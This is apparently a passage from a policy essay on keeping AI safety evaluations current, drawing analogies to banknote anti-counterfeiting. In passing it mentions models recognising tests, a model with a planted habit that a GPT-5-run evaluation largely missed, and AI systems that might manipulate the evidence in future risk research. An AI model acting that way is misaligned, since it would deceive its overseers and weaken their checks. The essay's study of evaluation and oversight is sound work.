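These rules set dates for assessing models, not for replacing the tests. A developer could run the same outdated test every three months, stay on schedule and learn very little. The European code partly guards against this by calling for state-of-the-art methods, but somebody still has to decide when a test no longer meets that standard.

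Fixed rules can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice warned that this threshold, which once covered a handful of models, could cover hundreds within a few years. They recommended reviewing the code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a reasonable interval for a legal text, but at METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows a hundredfold in that time.

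### Dates, triggers and reserves

A schedule based only on dates would replace some tests too early and others too late. An evaluator can also replace a test when its questions leak, scores approach the maximum, a new training method targets the tested behaviour, or models show signs of recognising the test. In 1993 the National Research Council recommended a similar approach for banknotes, in which expert panels would follow copying technology and forensic study of counterfeits would continue. It wanted the Treasury to notice threats before they led to counterfeits.

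The European code already uses triggers to decide when to test a model, though not when to replace a test. It also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. An evaluator could count back from that date to decide when to start building a new test. If a developer expects to reach the next level in 12 months and a suitable test takes nine months to build, work has to start within three months.

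Somebody has to watch for triggers, and a good score seldom makes anyone suspicious. tianpan.co's *The Eval That Quietly Went Stale* (2026), an engineer's article about testing ordinary AI products, points out that people investigate the cases a model fails but may not notice an outdated case that it passes. The article recommends recording when each case was written and when a person last confirmed that it was still valid. This takes little effort and would work just as well for safety tests. Scheduled dates would then be deadlines for checking a test, which is more sensible than replacing it automatically.

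Keeping a test in reserve would shorten the wait for a new one after a trigger is reached. Neither the European code's trigger points nor SB 53's annual review requires a reserve test, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which future evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Capability tests held in reserve also become outdated quickly. The Swiss National Bank kept its reserve banknotes for about a decade, but after only six months a capability test would be used on models with a time horizon three times as long. A behaviour test might stay useful for longer, since its value depends less on its difficulty.

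The reserve has to stay secret as well. When METR tests open-weight models, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to keep the data, because some of its tasks are private. An evaluator would also have to pay for a reserve test and leave it unused, without results, until something goes wrong.

### Separate layers and outside attacks

Safety tests could be one of several checks that are unlikely to fail together, like a cashier's touch and a bank's infrared sensor when checking banknotes. The European code combines testing before release with monitoring afterwards and reports of serious incidents. Anthropic's recommendations for highly trusted AI systems include limits on what a model can access, code review, monitoring, and evidence about the model's abilities and inclinations.

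Several checks may still share a weakness if the same AI model is used in all of them. In one of Gupta and colleagues' comparisons, a model with a planted habit scored only about one point above an ordinary one on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about six points above it when other models did. An evaluator who used GPT-5 throughout might have concluded that the habit was hardly there. Anthropic's policy raises a more worrying possibility, that AI systems will do much of the research behind future risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. Using different models and more human reviewers would reduce these risks, but it would cost more and take longer.

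A better test can also make people careless about other precautions. Schneier (2013) recounts in *Security Risks of Too Much Security* that, according to a police sergeant, people assumed Canada's new polymer notes were impossible to counterfeit and stopped checking them. A developer with an impressive new test might similarly monitor its models less after release.

Central banks have specialists try to copy a new note before they issue it. Developers do something similar when they pay outsiders to get around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's policy includes such bounties, but these attacks target the model rather than the test. A closer equivalent is to have a separate team deliberately make a model with a hidden fault and see whether the test catches it. Anthropic plans to do some of this, since its policy calls for adversarial exercises to check its own auditing methods. It would help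 to have outsiders do it before developers begin to rely on a test, because outsiders are less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

Outside review is still partly optional. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This helps prevent a company from choosing lenient reviewers. Reviewers also need time, and some testers told Axios that they were getting far less of it before releases, while their computing costs were rising (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). METR says that a time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, even with the test ready, so a newer test won't help if a developer allows less time than that.

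### Retiring old results

Counterfeiters keep copying old notes as long as shops accept them, and developers can likewise keep quoting good scores from outdated tests. San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for retiring tests. Their criteria include saturation, leaked answers, frequent errors, and tasks or assumptions that no longer matter. Reviewers would assess a test regularly, publish a report explaining what was wrong with it and how to interpret past results, and notify its users. If only part of the test had failed, they could replace that part and give the test a new version number.

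San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep lists of retired tests for the most dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to update the documents published with their models, and could appeal. When they wrote, no regulator required developers to reassess whether their tests were still valid. They don't set numerical thresholds, which makes the procedure adaptable but leaves much open to dispute, and a developer would probably appeal against retiring a test on which it led.

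The proposal resembles how Britain withdraws banknotes. Developers couldn't rely on a retired test as evidence that a new model was safe, but researchers could get permission to use it to study past models, much as the Bank of England still exchanges old notes.

The main drawback of refreshing evaluations is that new results are harder to compare with old ones. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time for models' time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to almost sevenfold. The estimate over the whole period stayed at 196 days. Readers who saw only the newer figure for recent models could easily mistake the effect of the new test for faster AI progress. Epoch AI ran into a related problem when it studied whether progress had accelerated, because few tests cover a wide enough range of models.

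Evaluators can make old and new scores easier to compare by running both tests on the same models for a while, although that roughly doubles the work. The ranking of models may hold up better than their scores when a test changes. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to repeat an Anthropic test of whether Claude models favour themselves when judging options, and got the same ranking of four models but different absolute scores. The ranking may be enough to decide which model is safer, but it can't show whether any of them is safe enough to release.

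### Counting what the tests missed

The European code requires developers to report serious incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the deadlines as 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for critical safety incidents. These rules are the nearest equivalents to sending every suspected fake banknote to the Secret Service, but they cover only serious cases. The European deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of the model's role, so incidents that nobody notices go unreported.

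Central banks estimate how many fakes they haven't found, and AI developers could do something similar by having two teams search the same sample of records separately. Suppose that one team finds 40 cases of misbehaviour and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 cases, or 30 percent. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 30 cases are about 30 percent of the total:

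30 ÷ 0.3 = 100

Together the teams found 58 different cases, so about 42 have yet to be found. The developer could then check whether its safety tests would have caught the 58, and use any the tests would have missed to design the next test.

The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same things, for instance because they use the same AI model to search. The work also takes a lot of staff time and may require access to customers' private conversations, so a developer could probably do it only for a sample. Even a small sample would help an evaluator decide whether a test needs replacing now.
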